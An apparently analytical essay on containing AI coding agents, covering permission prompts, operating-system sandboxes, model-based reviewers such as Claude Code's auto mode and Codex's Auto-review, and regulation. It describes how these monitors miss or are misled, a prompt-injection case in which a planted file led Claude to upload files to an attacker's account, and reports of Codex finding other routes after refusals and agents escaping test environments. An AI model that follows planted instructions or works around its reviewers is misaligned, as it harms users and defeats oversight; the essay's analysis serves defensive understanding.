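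Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users did so roughly twice as often but also interrupted the agent more often. Many experienced users had therefore changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

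OpenAI observed similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users let all commands beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself. These users worked for the company that built the agent, so lack of expertise is a poor explanation, as it was for the Fedora developers who disabled SELinux.

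### How far sandboxes help, and the missing count

Sandboxes greatly reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84 percent fewer prompts in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. The three companies measured different things, so their figures can't be used to rank the sandboxes.

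None of these figures shows how many users turned off a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, but give no share. Anthropic's 25 percent refers to permission prompts. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where skipping prompts is much less dangerous, and some sessions with prompts may have had no sandbox.

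The closest thing to a usage figure is for Cursor, where Betts and colleagues report that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. The rest could include requests from people who disabled it, preferred to approve each action, or had older versions. The figure doesn't separate these groups, a weakness it shares with Fedora's count of SELinux machines. Cursor had also been introducing the sandbox for only about three months, so the figure reflects use during the rollout, before habits had settled.

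The available data are therefore better evidence about prompts than about sandboxes. They show that when a control constantly interrupts people, they stop paying attention to it within one session, and many soon write rules to avoid it. The data do not yet show whether people will keep using a sandbox that rarely interrupts them. The companies also change their products every few months, so an apparent change in a user's habits may only be the result of a new default setting.

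### A model in place of the user

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, another AI model, called the classifier, reviews most actions that could do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Text planted in a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

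The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the human testers, or 89 percent. It did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though its experiment suggests that few people do so for long.

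Two further results are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company Trajectory Labs also made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09 percent succeeded without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

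In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, a second agent reviews an action only when Codex requests permission to do something the sandbox forbids. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex made 720 such requests, of which the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduced stops for human approval roughly 200-fold overall.

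Both companies warn that these reviewers can be wrong. In OpenAI's tests, people and programs sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox. In Codex's default setup, an action approved by mistake runs outside the sandbox, but the operating system still confines the rest. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is off by default, so a default session relies mostly on the classifier and a set of permission rules to limit the agent.

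Anthropic called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or other parts of the computer breaks the isolation. Administrators made much the same complaint about SELinux. Anthropic's alternative, a classifier, removes this work but is less predictable than a fixed rule.

### Stronger containment and its costs

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and its typical user cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine. The code can reach the folders the user selects but not the rest of the computer's files, and the user's login details stay outside the virtual machine.

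The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and could not help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine but still runs the agent's code inside it. It also moved local tool servers out, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic thinks moving the main program reduced security only minimally, since the virtual machine still confines the code. The tool servers are now like any other software the user installs, so administrators have to decide which to trust.

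Corporate customers also objected that their security teams' software, which tracks every program on a computer, could not monitor what Claude did inside the virtual machine that protected the computer from it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The virtual machine also failed to stop files from leaking through Anthropic's own servers. Cowork has to contact those servers, so its network rules allowed the connection. An outside researcher put hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule worked as written, but it did not check whose account received the files, just as the capability that allowed `send_money` could not check the recipient. Anthropic then added a filter that accepts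 only the current Cowork session's access token.

An internal Anthropic exercise shows how fixed limits can supplement a model's judgement. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. One step was to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's model-based defences look for actions the user did not ask for, but here the instruction came from the user. A rule blocking access to that file or address would still have stopped the leak.

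### What the platforms supply

Companies that make coding agents rely on existing operating system mechanisms, few of which were designed for agents. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016, meaning that Apple discourages new uses. Betts and colleagues chose Seatbelt because Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, while virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

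Linux includes the parts needed for a sandbox, but developers have to combine them. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, which restricts access to files. Claude Code and Codex use a free program called bubblewrap. On recent versions of Ubuntu, AppArmor's default mandatory policy stops bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs, so the administrator has to add an AppArmor profile before Claude Code's sandbox will work.

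Windows has been the hardest operating system to sandbox agents on. Betts and colleagues say that most of its sandboxing mechanisms suit browsers, not general programming tools. They run Cursor's Linux sandbox inside Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows and are working with Microsoft on better mechanisms. OpenAI has built a sandbox for native Windows, so a native sandbox is possible but takes more work.

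Cursor's developers also had to teach the agent about the sandbox. At first, it often retried a blocked command without requesting the permission it needed. It performed better once the error message named the restriction that had blocked the command. ActPlane's agents likewise complied far more often after an explanation.

Other companies sell containment as a product. Docker advertises sandboxes for running coding agents without approvals and argues that a developer who has to approve every action becomes the bottleneck. It is selling speed as much as security, which Honeywell could not do with SCOMP. Cloudflare offers cloud sandboxes in which a separate program adds login details to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. These descriptions come from the companies' marketing, which doesn't show how many customers have bought the products.

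### Personal agents in one trust domain

Isolation is weaker in many agents that people install to manage their email, files and calendars. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025 that can extend itself with add-ons called skills. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They found that in many agents of this type, the model, the agent's main program, its tools, its memory and its access to files share one trust domain. An operating system's kernel would separate these parts. Without that separation, an attacker who controls one part may be able to reach the others.

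Nvidia's NemoClaw addresses part of the problem by running the entire agent inside a sandbox. It restricts the agent to certain files and prevents it from accessing login details directly. Of the four agents, it was the only one that filtered all network traffic uniformly. But an attacker could still replace a trusted tool with another program. Like the other three, NemoClaw put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, so the output of one tool could influence the next.

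By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred the AI agent OpenClaw on GitHub, and it had over 100 published vulnerabilities. Starring a project only bookmarks it, so the count does not show how many people installed OpenClaw. Still, like the ordinary computers that outsold secure ones, OpenClaw attracted wide interest despite its weak isolation, which suggests that this weakness did not put many people off trying it.

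### Legal and purchasing requirements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly specifies results. For high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, it calls for an appropriate level of cybersecurity and for human oversight, but leaves the technical means to the developer. It also calls for human overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely on a system automatically, the habit Anthropic measured. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

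Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Agents have already got out of test environments, so the duty to report already matters in practice. The Act does not name a sandbox, a reference monitor or any other mechanism, so a company could try to comply with a classifier, an operating-system limit or both.

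In the United States, official work has concentrated on how agents identify themselves and what services let them do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has opened a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It also cites an NSA report that identified authentication and authorization as gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Both can shape later rules, but unlike "C2 by '92", neither requires an agency to buy a particular kind of product.

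Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that about 41 percent offered their tools without any authentication. Researchers also tested 119 servers that did use a standard login system and found at least one flaw in each server's login system. A sandbox on the user's computer cannot fix these weaknesses because they are in the remote service.

Employers can impose stricter rules on AI agents than the law does, including forms of mandatory access control. For its own use, OpenAI allows Codex to run only in sandboxed modes and requires approval for unfamiliar network addresses. Anthropic lets a company's administrators require Claude Code to run in its sandbox and to ignore project settings that would loosen the sandbox.

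Customers do not always use this power to require an operating-system limit. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's named customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Another, the payroll company Gusto, adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading engineers to skip permission checks altogether. Cursor says it has moved many large companies, including Nvidia, onto its sandbox. These examples show that some employers are willing to set agent limits centrally, whether the limit is a sandbox that the kernel enforces or a classifier that misleading text can fool. The vendors chose the examples, so they are not evidence of what the average buyer wants.
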